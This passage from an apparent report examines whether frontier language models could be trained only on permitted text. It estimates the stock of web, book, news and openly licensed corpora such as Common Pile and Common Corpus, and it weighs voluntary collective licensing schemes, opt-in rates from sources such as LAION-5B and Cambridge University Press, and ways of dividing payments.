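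Epoch AI's revised forecast starts from the indexed web, removes low-quality text, and multiplies the remainder by up to five to allow for training on the same text more than once. The estimated stock is about 300 trillion tokens including repeats, with a range from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by averaging the past growth trend of the largest datasets, about 2.4 times a year, with a projection based on future computation. Projected demand meets the stock at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 operations.

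Data Stewards notes that the AI Index, a widely read annual survey of the field, still repeats the forecast's 2026–2032 range. But disclosed datasets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. At 2.4 times a year, they would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 86 trillion in 2026, but DeepSeek disclosed 33 trillion. At the pace between those two models, about 1.5 times a year, disclosed training runs would not reach 400 trillion tokens until 2032 or 2033. Computation is also far short of 5 × 10^28 operations, which is 500 times the figure that most of 2026's Claude models stayed under. The forecast's median of 2028 now looks too early, although an undisclosed run at a leading laboratory could be much larger than any of these.

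Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. At that rate, which leaves no time for thinking, about 1.9 million people would need a year to type 18 trillion tokens.

The forecast counts every usable page on the indexed web, whether or not the owner would allow training, and for licensing this matters more than the forecast's date. A developer who needs permission starts with much less text and could run out before finishing a single frontier model.

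### The New York Times comparison

Sag illustrates how little text individual rightsholders have with a calculation from earlier work with the legal scholar Peter Yu, which found that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. This implies 47 million tokens a year, or nearly 100,000 words a day. An archive that the newspaper released to researchers contains about 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, or some 88,000 a year, so Sag's rate implies an average article of only about 400 words. If the true average is 800, the estimate falls to 160,000 years. Either way, the newspaper has written only a small fraction of the text in Llama 3's corpus. At Sag's rate, its entire output since 1851 is about 8 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the corpus.

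The comparison is sound for one newspaper but is a poor guide to how much text rightsholders hold in general. Ten thousand papers as productive as the *Times* would take 32 years to write as much text as Llama 3's corpus contains, and the less productive papers assumed in the table would take 150. Books are a better test. The corpus is as long as 113 million novels, and Google counted 130 million books in existence, so the gap looks small when the corpus is compared with all books.

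Sag could fairly reply that nobody owns all the books. In his view, only the owners of large collections are worth the trouble of licensing, and together they don't have enough text. Even a generous version of Stratton's case for publishers falls short. If each of the roughly 110 members of the Association of American Publishers had 100,000 titles to license, which most surely do not, the total would be 11 million books, or about 1.5 trillion tokens, a twelfth of what a frontier run needs. Foreign publishers would have to supply eleven times as much again to make up the difference.

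Sag's conclusion about large rightsholders therefore still holds, with better evidence than the newspaper provides. He also argues in *A handful of cherries does not make a sundae* that models need diverse text as well as a lot of it, and books and newspapers contain little of the casual, technical and argumentative writing common on forums.

### What is left after subtraction

The 17 trillion token figure for books includes text that no developer could currently license. Much of it exists only on paper. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books, or about 5.3 trillion tokens, and no larger collection of scans is publicly known. Developers can scan more. The record in *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books. But a developer has to find a copy of a book before scanning it, and many books survive in only a few libraries.

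The count should also exclude duplicates and copyrighted books whose owners can't be traced. If a third of the scanned books are other editions of the same works, removing them leaves about 3.6 trillion tokens. If half of the remaining books are in copyright and have no traceable owner, removing those leaves 1.8 trillion. Both fractions are guesses, but even without the second subtraction, books would supply only a fifth of the 18 trillion tokens.

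Nearly all of the 0.8 trillion tokens in journal articles might remain, because publishers have digitised most articles and a few large companies control many of the rights. More of the news text would be lost, because older newspapers are often undigitised or badly scanned, and hundreds of papers print the same agency story. If a fifth of the news text remains, that is 1 trillion tokens.

Professional writing that is digital, distinct and either free to use or traceable to an owner might therefore total about 3.6 trillion tokens, a fifth of the 18 trillion. Because computation scales with the square of the amount of text, this would support a run only about a twenty-fifth the size of the 10^26 example, unless the developer trained on the text more than once. The estimate also assumes that every owner agrees to license their work.

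The remaining 14 trillion or so tokens would have to come mostly from the web. The indexed web holds 51 to 204 trillion usable tokens, so developers would need permission for between 7% and 28% of them. That text belongs to a vast number of site owners, bloggers and forum users, many of whom can no longer be reached. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. At those rates, between a fifth and four fifths of the pages online ten years ago have disappeared, often along with the only contact address for their authors.

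## Openly licensed and public domain text

Public domain and openly licensed text needs no negotiation, but the sceptics' second premise is that there is far too little of it to train a frontier model. Several groups have collected as much of this text as they could, which tests that premise directly.

### Building the Common Pile

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and a dozen partners released the Common Pile v0.1 in June 2025. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes the dataset, which contains about 7.6 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. The team accepted a text if it was in the public domain or if its licence met the Open Definition, a standard published by the Open Knowledge Foundation. CC BY and the MIT software licence qualify, as does CC BY-SA, a "share-alike" licence that requires anyone who shares an adaptation to do so on the same terms.

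Most of the 30 sources are archives that publish in bulk and state the legal status of what they hold. They include American patents, 6.7 million American court cases, British parliamentary debates, scientific papers under open licences, books published before 1929, and copies of Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The code comes from the Stack v2, an archive of public software projects. Kandpal and colleagues kept a project only if every licence detected in it was open.

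Ordinary web pages needed more checking. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those available, for pages marked CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 (which waives copyright altogether). This method makes many mistakes because the marker may apply only to a single photograph in a fully copyrighted article. They therefore checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept the 537 where the licence covered all the text.

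Nearly half of the largest sites with an open-licence marker were not openly licensed throughout. The method also dropped every site outside the top 1,000, including small blogs whose owners had chosen an open licence. The remaining 537 sites supplied 260 gigabytes of text, which filtering reduced to 58 gigabytes.

Kandpal and colleagues filtered out non-English text, badly scanned pages, toxic text and near-duplicates. They filtered code much more strictly, keeping only 15 programming languages and, within those, only code that an automatic classifier rated as educational and well documented.

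| Type of text | Gigabytes before filtering | Gigabytes after | Tokens after (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1,003 | 661 | 165 |
| Scientific papers | 371 | 351 | 88 |
| Code | 4,775 | 260 | 65 |
| Old books | 244 | 137 | 34 |
| Technical forums and chat logs | 165 | 135 | 34 |
| Court cases and government documents | 169 | 128 | 32 |
| Wikis | 528 | 71 | 18 |
| Web pages and news | 261 | 58 | 15 |
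| Video transcripts | 22 | 19 | 5 |
| Open textbooks and academic books | 19 | 16 | 4 |
| Question-answering and similar datasets | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 7,558 | 1,838 | 460 |

The token counts are calculated at four bytes per token, which is consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' figures. The unfiltered collection is then about 1.9 trillion tokens, or a tenth of the 18 trillion that a frontier run needs, and the filtered collection is 2.6% of that requirement. Because computation grows with the square of the amount of text, the unfiltered collection is enough, without repeating any text, for a run with about 1/90 of the computation in the 10^26 example, and the filtered collection is enough for about 1/1,600. A developer who needed more text could filter less strictly, but most of what they recovered would be code.

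### Other open corpora

Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, is the closest in size to the Common Pile. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) count 2.0 trillion tokens, 1.14 trillion of them in the public domain. Their corpus covers many languages and relies heavily on library scans of old books and newspapers. They say it is large enough to train only small models.

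KL3M consists almost entirely of government and legal documents, because its makers reject share-alike licences. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) reports 580 billion tokens for a curated version, while other researchers put the whole collection at 1.2 to 1.35 trillion. The older Open License Corpus is much smaller and includes conversations from the forum Hacker News, which has no open licence, as Kandpal and colleagues point out.

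Two further projects each focus on one European language. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) combines 41 sources of German text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the public part of the training text for GPT-NL, a Dutch model that the government of the Netherlands is funding.

| Corpus | Main languages | Size | Tokens (trillions) | Largest parts |
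|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | English | 0.85 TB | 0.23 | Public domain text and code |
| KL3M | English | 3 TB | 0.58 (curated version) | American government and legal documents |
| Common Pile, unfiltered | English | 7.6 TB | 1.9 | Code, patents |
| Common Pile, filtered | English | 1.8 TB | 0.46 | Patents, scientific papers, code |
| Common Corpus | English, French, German | 7.4 TB | 2.0 | Old books and newspapers, government documents |
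| German Commons | German | – | 0.15 | Old newspapers and books |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | English, Dutch, German | – | 0.52 | Code, old English books, scientific papers |

These corpora overlap a great deal. The German Commons started from the German part of Common Corpus, and GPT-NL took all its code and most of its English from the same corpus. The Common Pile and Common Corpus both include Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and the same American court cases. Merging Common Corpus, the filtered Common Pile, the curated KL3M, and the text that the German and Dutch projects collected themselves would give about 3.2 trillion tokens before removing the remaining overlap, or less than a fifth of 18 trillion.

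Releases in 2026 have not changed this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), published in October, adds 3.1 billion words of pre-1918 Polish. *Under the Influence* (2026), a November study of how individual training documents affect a model, still gives the size of Common Corpus as 2 trillion tokens.

### Wrong, missing and disputed licences

Even 3.2 trillion may be too high, because some of the text carries a licence that its copyright owner never granted. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "licence laundering" for reposting a protected work under an open licence, usually without any right to do so. For example, they downloaded the archives of some 330,000 independent wikis and had to remove those that appeared to be collections of transcripts or of song lyrics, which the songwriters had not agreed to license.

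The Common Pile and Common Corpus handle this problem differently. Common Corpus includes transcripts of about 2 million YouTube videos that uploaders had labelled CC BY. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues rejected that dataset and hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material, which gave them 1.1 million videos. They also rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly papers known to have inaccurate licence records. Common Corpus relies on OpenAlex for much of its 281 billion tokens of scientific text.

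Bommarito and colleagues go further and say that even a cursory look at Common Corpus turns up a significant amount of protected or restricted text. They give no figures, and they were launching a competing corpus. Gienapp and colleagues provide better evidence, having applied stricter licence and quality checks to the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus and kept 70 billion. Since poor quality accounts for some of that loss, false or unclear licences probably affect well under 38% of the German text. But Gienapp and colleagues accepted the licences stated by libraries and other institutions without independently auditing them.

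People also mistake a licence on a collection for a licence on the documents inside it. Dolma and FineWeb, two very large datasets drawn mostly from web crawls, carry the open licence ODC-By, which covers the compilers' rights in the database and leaves the copyright in each page with its author. Someone searching for "open" training data would therefore find trillions of tokens that only the compilers had licensed.

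Share-alike licences raise a different problem. The owner has given permission, but nobody knows whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training text. If it does, a developer who trained on Wikipedia might have to release the model under Wikipedia's licence. Van Oort and colleagues excluded all share-alike text because they considered this a real risk for a commercial model. In place of Wikipedia, they used 1.3 billion tokens of Dutch sentences built from Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone may use without conditions.

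Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, what complying with the licence would involve. The foundation replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough, and that many AI companies may be breaking the licence. Bommarito and colleagues warn that a claim for breach of contract might survive even if copyright law requires no permission.

Excluding share-alike text would reduce the volume only slightly but remove a lot of useful text. Wikis and Stack Exchange, which are largely share-alike, make up about 9% of the tokens in the filtered Common Pile, but Kandpal and colleagues drew about 23% of the training mixture for their Comma models from them.

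Missing records, by contrast, make the stock look smaller than it is. Public domain works often have no licence to find. EleutherAI's release announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*, says that only a minority of out-of-copyright works carry a machine-readable mark, and that libraries often state the status in a website's small print. Publication dates alone do not establish the status either, since a Polish novel from 1910 is still protected if its author died in 1960. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, where every text predates 1918, the holding libraries confirm public domain status for only 84% of the Internet Archive material by volume.

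Many website owners also show their licence as an image badge, which a text search misses, and some write contradictions such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". Van Oort and colleagues helped to build a more careful detector that records where on a page the licence appears, since a licence in the footer is more likely to cover the whole site than one beside a picture. It found 149 billion tokens in eight languages across seven Common Crawl snapshots, including 2.8 billion in Dutch.

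The Dutch team then kept only sites with CC BY or CC0 throughout, required the licence to be in the header or footer, and checked the largest sites by hand. This left about 37 million words, roughly 1.5% of the Dutch total. Duplicates and share-alike sites such as Wikipedia account for some of the loss, so the percentage does not measure how many licences were false. Even if all 149 billion tokens were distinct and correctly labelled, they would make up 0.8% of the tokens in a frontier training run.

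### What open text contains and what it lacks

Open text is plentiful where the law or an institution makes it open by default, which has little to do with what a language model needs to learn. The American government does not hold copyright in its employees' official writing, research funders often require open publication, and programmers have a long tradition of sharing code. Old books are open because their copyrights have expired.

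Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source separately and found that the size of a source was a poor guide to its quality. Patents are the clearest example. They make up 36% of the filtered Common Pile, but they are repetitive and unlike normal prose. The researchers used only a quarter of the patent text, which made up 4% of the Comma training mixture.

The scarce material is mostly what people write for each other outside work. Kandpal and colleagues name personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport as poorly covered. News is almost absent. The Common Pile draws on 20 openly licensed news outlets, which together supply about 63 million tokens, or about as much as the *New York Times* publishes in 16 months at the rate Sag calculated.

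Recent books are nearly as rare. Kandpal and colleagues got about 3 billion tokens from an index of open-access academic books, equivalent to some 22,000 novels, and hardly any of that text is likely to be fiction. Older books are easier to find, but their language and facts are dated. News and cultural texts make up 82% of the tokens in the German Commons. Most of these come from historical newspapers and out-of-copyright literature, so a model trained mainly on this corpus would reflect imperial Germany more than present-day Germany.

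The shortage is worst outside a few European languages. English accounts for nearly half of Common Corpus. The corpus has 36 billion tokens of Latin, but only 2.7 billion of Arabic, 2.2 billion of Chinese and 0.46 billion of Hindi. This is partly because Langlais and colleagues took their cultural texts only from institutions in the United States and the EU.

Langlais and colleagues describe an "open data paradox" in which much of the best open material is hard to find online and rarely included in the usual training datasets. They found that less than 2% of pages overlapped between Common Corpus and the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb. One reason is that web datasets mostly keep ordinary web pages, while many reports and papers are PDFs. Collectors could therefore still find a good deal more open text.

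### How fast the stock can grow

Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile, or 3.8 terabytes, dates from 2020 or later. That is roughly 190 billion tokens a year before filtering. At that rate, the collection would take about 85 years to reach 18 trillion tokens. If the collection instead doubled every five years, it would reach that size in the early 2040s. Most of the corpus is code, so much of its growth probably is too. Models write a growing share of new code, and Kandpal and colleagues exclude generated text on principle.

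Other sources grow more slowly. Another year's worth of books leaves copyright in the United States every January, but American publishers issued only around 10,000 new titles in 1930, or about 1.3 billion tokens. Even if every new scholarly article carried an open licence, 3 million articles a year at 8,000 tokens each would add only 24 billion tokens.

Existing archives could supply more public domain text. If a quarter of the 40 million books that Google has scanned are out of copyright, they contain about 1.3 trillion tokens, though Common Corpus already has some of these books and Google would have to release the scans. Better scanning software would also help. EleutherAI says that libraries digitised many of the Common Pile's nearly 300,000 library books with outdated software, and filtering removed about 44% of the Common Pile's old-book text, partly because of poor scans.

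Governments are the other large source. Van Oort and colleagues gathered about 23 billion tokens of Dutch council papers, official announcements, parliamentary records and court rulings, or nearly 1,300 tokens for each of the country's 18 million people. If all high-income countries, with about 1.4 billion people, published as much per person, the total would be about 1.8 trillion tokens. Much of it would be repetitive, because court rulings reuse the same phrases and councils publish the same document several times.

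Adding the scanned books and the government papers to today's 3.2 trillion tokens gives about 6 trillion, or a third of what a frontier run needs. This total is optimistic because it ignores overlap and filtering. Access can also get worse while the licence stays the same, because an open licence lets people copy a work but does not oblige the host to make copying easy. In July 2024, Stack Exchange stopped posting its regular data releases to the Internet Archive, and Kandpal and colleagues found that the replacement files lacked many questions still visible on the sites.

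GPT-NL's public corpus contains little about recent events, so its developers asked for more text. A consortium of Dutch news publishers and other partners agreed to supply about 25 billion more tokens, which increased the project's Dutch text by more than two thirds. Unlike the public corpus, this text is only for GPT-NL, so another developer would need its own agreement. If publishers in all high-income countries contributed as much per inhabitant, they would supply about 1.9 trillion tokens, nearly as much as Common Corpus contains.

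## Voluntary collective licences and how many rightsholders join

A collecting society would spare the next developer a separate negotiation like the Dutch one, but only if enough rightsholders join. The sceptics' third premise is that too few would. Several groups have measured the share of people who consent when given the chance, and their results range from under one in a thousand to over half.

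### How a collecting society works

A society's authority comes from its mandates, the contracts in which rightsholders allow it to license particular uses of their works. A mandate to license photocopying rarely mentions AI, so societies have had to ask their members for permission to license AI uses. In the EU, members may choose which categories of rights to hand over. Members of the Swedish music society Stim decided in May 2026 to create a separate category for AI, which Stim (2026) presents as a way to give them choice and control. A songwriter could then let the society handle radio royalties but withhold AI rights.

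A collective licence covers only the works under mandate, which can be far fewer than the membership suggests. When Stim launched a licence for AI music in September 2025, Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that it had signed on behalf of its 100,000 artists. But the licence applies only to works whose creators explicitly agreed, according to the music distributor RouteNote, and Stim said the pilot included only a limited number of works.

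A society's tariff, or price list, may set a flat annual fee, an amount per employee or a share of the customer's revenue. Competition law limits what a society can do because it sets one price for works that would otherwise compete. ASCAP has operated under a court-supervised settlement since 1941. In 1979 the US Supreme Court declined to treat blanket licences as automatically illegal after a broadcaster challenged them as price-fixing, partly because songwriters remained free to sell licences themselves. The new AI schemes for text also let members make their own deals.

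A collective licence lists the uses it permits, and these vary widely for AI. An office worker who pastes a journal article into a chatbot needs permission to use it in a prompt. A search engine that finds news stories and passes them to a model to help it answer a question needs permission for retrieval. Neither use adds text to a pretraining corpus, which requires a licence to train. Some training licences may cover only fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on specialised text.

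Finally, the society deducts its costs and divides the rest, which involves matching works to payees, resolving disputes and sending payments abroad. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, gathered 2024 figures from 19 European societies and found an average overhead of 10.1%. The 19, out of 163 the study lists, are mostly large music and photocopying societies in Western Europe. The average also combines different measures of cost, since some societies publish a cost ratio and others only their total spending. A new scheme with hundreds of thousands of members, each owed a few euros, would probably keep more than a tenth of the money.

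If a developer paid €20 million for a repertoire of 2 million books, a 10.1% deduction would leave about €18 million, or €9 a book. If the author and publisher shared that equally, each would receive €4.50 per title. ASCAP would pay an amount that small by direct deposit but not by cheque.

### The schemes on offer

The British scheme has gone furthest in asking publishers for training rights in text. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) built it with Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which acts for publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which acts for writers. The CLA promised to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025 (*CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence*), but publishers received the invitation to opt in only in March 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*).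 The CLA has built an online store where AI companies would download the text, so they would get clean files as well as permission.

According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*, each publisher chooses which works to include and whether AI companies may use them for training, fine-tuning or retrieval. A publisher could therefore join the scheme without adding any pretraining text. In March the CLA was in early talks with AI companies. By the autumn, Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* still called collective licensing "a possible route", gave no take-up figures and named no customer. PLS represents over 4,500 publishers and ALCS over 125,000 writers, but far fewer may have joined the scheme for AI.

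Under a separate British licence, the CLA's ordinary business licence, staff have been able to use works from participating publishers in prompts since May 2025, but not to train or fine-tune models, as Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* explains. In July 2026 PLS began consulting on similar rights for schools and universities, again excluding training. PLS also asked whether publishers should take part by default, according to ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026). A default would raise participation immediately, but it would treat a member's silence as consent.

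In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center sells companies an annual licence to millions of works. It has added AI rights from participating publishers, but only for use inside the customer's own organisation (Cader, *CCC Announces Collective Solution for Internal AI Licenses*). Its AI Systems Training License would cover models for outside users, which is what a frontier developer needs. In its undated announcement, *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing*, the Center says that it "will be launching" this licence. In May 2026 Australia's Copyright Agency listed it among the solutions that foreign societies were developing, but the same list included licences already on sale, so it is unclear whether this one is available yet.

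The Australian society's own AI licensing covers only prompts so far. According to Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* (2026), businesses have been able to use licensed news articles in workplace AI tools since May 2025, and the society planned to add journal articles and other works in mid-2026, where members authorised it. It is still consulting members about licensing for retrieval and model development.

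Stim's licence does cover training, but on music. It began as a deliberately limited pilot with two start-ups, according to Music Business Worldwide, and is open to any AI company that meets the society's criteria. The first company to use it, Songfox, lets fans and creators make AI-generated songs. GEMA has since put together a licensed music dataset for training. Neither would give a language model much text beyond lyrics.

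Yahoo is the biggest name to buy a collective licence so far. The licence comes from the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective, which grew out of a technical standard that lets a website state its terms to visiting crawlers. Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo agreed in November 2026 to pay a blanket fee for content in its AI search engine, Scout. This too is a licence for retrieval, and the fee rises with the revenue that the content helps to earn.

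| Scheme | Material | Uses covered | Status in late 2026 | Announced customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLA, PLS and ALCS (UK) | Books, journals, magazines, news | Training, fine-tuning or retrieval, as each publisher chooses | Inviting publishers since March 2026 | None |
| Copyright Clearance Center, training licence (US) | Published text | Training models for outside users | Announced, launch unclear | None |
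| Copyright Clearance Center, annual licence (US) | Millions of published works | AI use inside the customer's organisation | On sale | Subscribing businesses |
| Copyright Agency (Australia) | News, with other text to follow | Prompts | On sale since May 2025 | Australian businesses |
| Stim (Sweden) | Music | Training music models | Pilot since September 2025 | Songfox |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Web publishers' content | AI search | First licence in November 2026 | Yahoo |

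No frontier developer appears among the announced customers for a collective training licence. One reason is that the law may not require them to buy one. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026), a legal adviser in the Finnish government, asks whether Nordic societies may properly sell licences for uses that copyright exceptions already allow. Still thinks it obvious that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers, but accepts that it remains uncertain how far the text and data mining exception covers generative AI. If the exception does cover training, a European rightsholder who wants payment must first reserve the right and then join a scheme, because joining alone offers the developer a permission it may already have.

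Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, expects the large companies to buy anyway. He told Tobitt that good text is getting scarcer as publishers block crawlers, that lawsuits make legal certainty more valuable, and that AI companies are starting to realise they depend on writers. The first two reasons are plausible. But publishers gain little by joining a scheme without customers, and developers gain little by paying for a scheme that covers few works. Low participation in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of participation if the law required a licence.

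### How many say yes

The lowest measured opt-in rate is for images. LAION-5B is a public list of about 5 billion captioned web images that developers have used to train image generators. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) reports that about 7 in 10,000 rightsholders in the dataset had actively opted in to training and about 2 in 100 had opted out. It also reports that fewer than 1 in 10,000 images were clearly licensed for unrestricted use.

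Nobody was paying these rightsholders, so Peukert sets the reward for opting in at zero. Almost 98% of them expressed no choice. The opt-out rate is close to what Lawenda found on central European websites, so a few per cent may be typical when people have to act without prompting.

If web owners opted in at the rate in the image data, 7 in 10,000, the 51 to 204 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web would shrink to between 36 and 143 billion. A frontier training run would need 7% to 28% of the full 51 to 204 trillion, which is 100 to 400 times that opt-in rate.

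Cambridge University Press, which has about 45,000 academic books available, got a very different result by asking authors directly before licensing their books for AI. By January 2025 it had written to some 17,000 authors, and a majority had opted in. The press believed that a clause on derivative uses in its existing contracts already allowed such licences, but reasoned that nobody had foreseen this technology when signing them. Authors receive 20% of the net licensing revenue, and the press treats silence as a refusal. Ben Denne, who directs academic book publishing at the press, describes the scheme in Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025).

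The press also said that only a small minority had declined, according to a Bookseller report quoted by VIU Library. So most of the authors who had not opted in had probably not replied. Some may still do so, since Cambridge planned to let people join later. Denne thinks some were waiting to see how AI companies would use the books.

The share of books cleared is lower than the share of authors who agree, because every contracted author of a co-written book has to consent. Denne says a sizable number of books remain uncleared because only some of their authors agreed. For edited volumes, the press asks only the editors, who decide for the contributors. Denne says writing to every contributor would be impossible.

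The evidence for journals is thinner. In *The Third Option*, Ochiai (2026) says that asking authors to license their old articles is expensive and that it is uncertain how many would agree. Ochiai would instead ask each author once, just after the journal accepts the article, and offer something in return. The licensed stock would grow slowly, since a whole year's articles come to only about 24 billion tokens.

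Surveys suggest that more writers support collective licences for AI training than have signed up to any scheme so far. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that about 81% of British authors in an ALCS survey would welcome such a licence. However, 72% also wanted to keep a right to opt out. The International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations (IFRRO), the umbrella body for photocopying societies, surveyed nearly 2,000 people worldwide in 2026. More than half thought AI-specific licences would greatly improve their finances (Albanese, 2026, *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues*).

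Both surveys came from organisations that would run such licences, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer. More than 90% of IFRRO's respondents said that generative AI had already hurt rightsholders' earnings. Respondents who welcomed a licence also did not commit to a particular fee or customer. The Cambridge figure is much better evidence because it is based on what authors signed.

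This evidence covers one group, academic authors, who usually earn little from their books and want people to read and cite them. The press had their addresses and told them that attribution was a condition of any deal. A novelist who lives on royalties might refuse more often, and a blogger would not receive the letter.

### Who joins, and whether money would change it

Joining a collective licence takes about as much effort for a small rightsholder as for a large one, but the payment grows with the number of works. At €4.50 a title, a publisher with 10,000 books would receive €45,000, and a novelist with two books would receive €9. The publisher will read the contract, but the novelist may reasonably ignore it even if she has no objection to her books being used for training.

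The owners who act, whether they license their work or opt out, are therefore mostly professionals. Peukert notes that a small number of rightsholders, such as stock photography sites, account for most of the works that opt-out tools cover. Lawenda warns that samples of popular websites exaggerate opt-outs, because large, professionally managed sites opt out far more often than others. A voluntary text scheme would tend to collect textbooks, journals and trade magazines. It would tend to miss recipes, repair advice and arguments between strangers, which open corpora also lack.

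Mistrust also keeps some people out, because, as Hutiri and colleagues point out, anyone who agrees to training must trust the developer to honour the terms indefinitely. The corpus will therefore lack work by those who trust AI companies least, and there is no reason to expect them to write like everyone else.

In Peukert's model, the value of an AI system is proportional to σ^2.88, where σ is the share of all works available for training, so losing half the works cuts the value to about 14% of what it was. He derived the exponent from how images in LAION-5B are spread across subjects and did not measure any model's performance. The estimate is surely too pessimistic for language models, whose prediction loss on new text changes only slowly with the size of the corpus. The underlying point is sound, however, because if the missing half were the pages belonging to amateurs, the corpus would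 lose some kinds of material entirely, whereas losing half the pages at random would leave some of everything.

Payment could raise participation, and the same model gives a formula for how much. If *r* is the share of AI revenue that goes to rightsholders, the fraction who opt in is

1 / (1 + e^(−404.5 × (*r* − 0.018)))

With no payment, this gives the 0.07% in the image data. A royalty of 1% of revenue raises the share to about 4%, a 1.8% royalty raises it to half, and a 2.5% royalty raises it to about 94%. If that were right, a modest royalty would solve most of the problem.

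But the data fix only one point on the curve, the one at zero payment. The number 404.5, which determines how sharply people respond to money, is Peukert's earlier estimate from an experiment on how much American users would have to be paid to give up AI. That experiment did not measure how writers respond to royalties. With a number a tenth as large, the formula would fit the image data equally well, but half the rightsholders would join only at a royalty of 18%.

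YouTube provides better evidence that payment matters. Its Content ID system detects when an upload contains a rightsholder's work and lets the rightsholder either block the video or take the advertising income from it. Peukert reports that by 2021 the system had handled hundreds of millions of claims and that rightsholders chose the income in more than 90% of them. Choosing it takes almost no effort, because the software finds the use and presents the options. However, these rightsholders had already signed up, and blocking a video earns them nothing, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would join a new scheme.

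At Cambridge, money may have mattered less than being asked. The press had no deals in place when most of the authors agreed, so they were accepting 20% of an unknown sum. Many thought AI might help spread their work. The gap between 0.07% and more than half could come from the royalty, the personal letter, the trusted sender or the kind of author, and the two studies cannot separate these causes.

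The cheapest way to reach people who write on the web would be through the companies that host their writing. Peukert expects low participation from an opt-in rule unless a collecting society or platform makes joining easier. A blog host could show each customer a single question and a price. Lawenda's findings on vendor defaults suggest that the result would depend heavily on which answer the host preselected. A host that enrolled all its customers by default would have a large repertoire, but most of the people in it would never have chosen to join.

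### The objection that there are too many owners

Sag's main point, that small owners are not worth licensing from and large ones have too little text, also applies to voluntary schemes. In a 2026 *PNAS* article, Samuelson expressed her own doubts about collective licences for training.

Roy Kaufman of the Copyright Clearance Center and Daniel Gervais, a law professor who has written widely on collecting societies, agree with Stratton that the licences needed for professional writing are few and affordable. Collecting societies also weaken Sag's assumption that small owners are not worth the trouble. A developer would never negotiate with a local history press that has 40 titles, but it costs a society little to add one more member to an existing scheme. West says PLS can be most useful for this niche material, which is scattered among many rightsholders.

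Defenders of collective licences are right that they reduce the number of contracts needed. The British scheme alone could in principle replace separate negotiations with 4,500 publishers. Supplying enough text is harder. At 133,000 tokens a book, Cambridge's 45,000 titles contain about 6 billion tokens. A frontier run uses 18 trillion tokens, which would require 3,000 presses of that size, with every author agreeing.

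The earlier estimate of 3.6 trillion tokens for all usable professional writing was based on a guess that half of all scanned books have no traceable owner. Peukert cites a 2010 study that found owners untraceable for only about 13% of in-copyright books in the EU, although the share reached 95% for early twentieth-century newspapers. Using 13% for books raises the total to about 4.9 trillion tokens.

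If rightsholders licensed 60% of that text, roughly in line with Cambridge, voluntary licences would supply 2.9 trillion tokens. Adding the 3.2 trillion tokens of open text gives about 6 trillion, or a third of what a frontier run needs, though this counts some old books twice. Without repeating text, a developer could use this supply for a run about a ninth as large as the 10^26 example. The third premise therefore holds for a full frontier corpus, but voluntary licensing could nearly double the supply of permitted text. It would also add recent books, journalism and current science, which open corpora mostly lack.

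### The objection that nobody can trace the use

Sag also objects that nobody can tell which works shaped a model's answer, so a collecting society would have no sound basis for dividing the fee. A music society, by comparison, can count how often a radio station plays a song.

It is hard to tell how much each book contributed to a model, because training adjusts the same parameters in response to every text. To measure a novel's exact contribution, a developer would have to train the model again without it and compare the two, which for a million books means a million extra training runs. Even then, the effect of one novel among trillions of tokens would usually be smaller than the random variation between two runs on identical data. Researchers can estimate influence with less computation, but a collecting society would have to defend these approximations to members who were paid less than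 they expected.

Defenders of collective licensing, including Kaufman and Gervais, answer that photocopying societies have never traced each use either. These societies survey a sample of institutions or divide the money according to which works are on the market, and rightsholders have tolerated the approximate results for decades.

Cambridge has settled on a similar rule. Asked how the press would share out a hypothetical $5 million, Denne said it would divide a fee for model training across the list of titles. It would pay by use instead if the licensee could report how often it used each title, as a retrieval tool can. The Internet Licensing Collective already pays by use for AI search. A publisher whose article only helps check a fact may receive less than one whose detailed results appear in the answer with a credit, according to Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like"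 collective AI content licensing model*.

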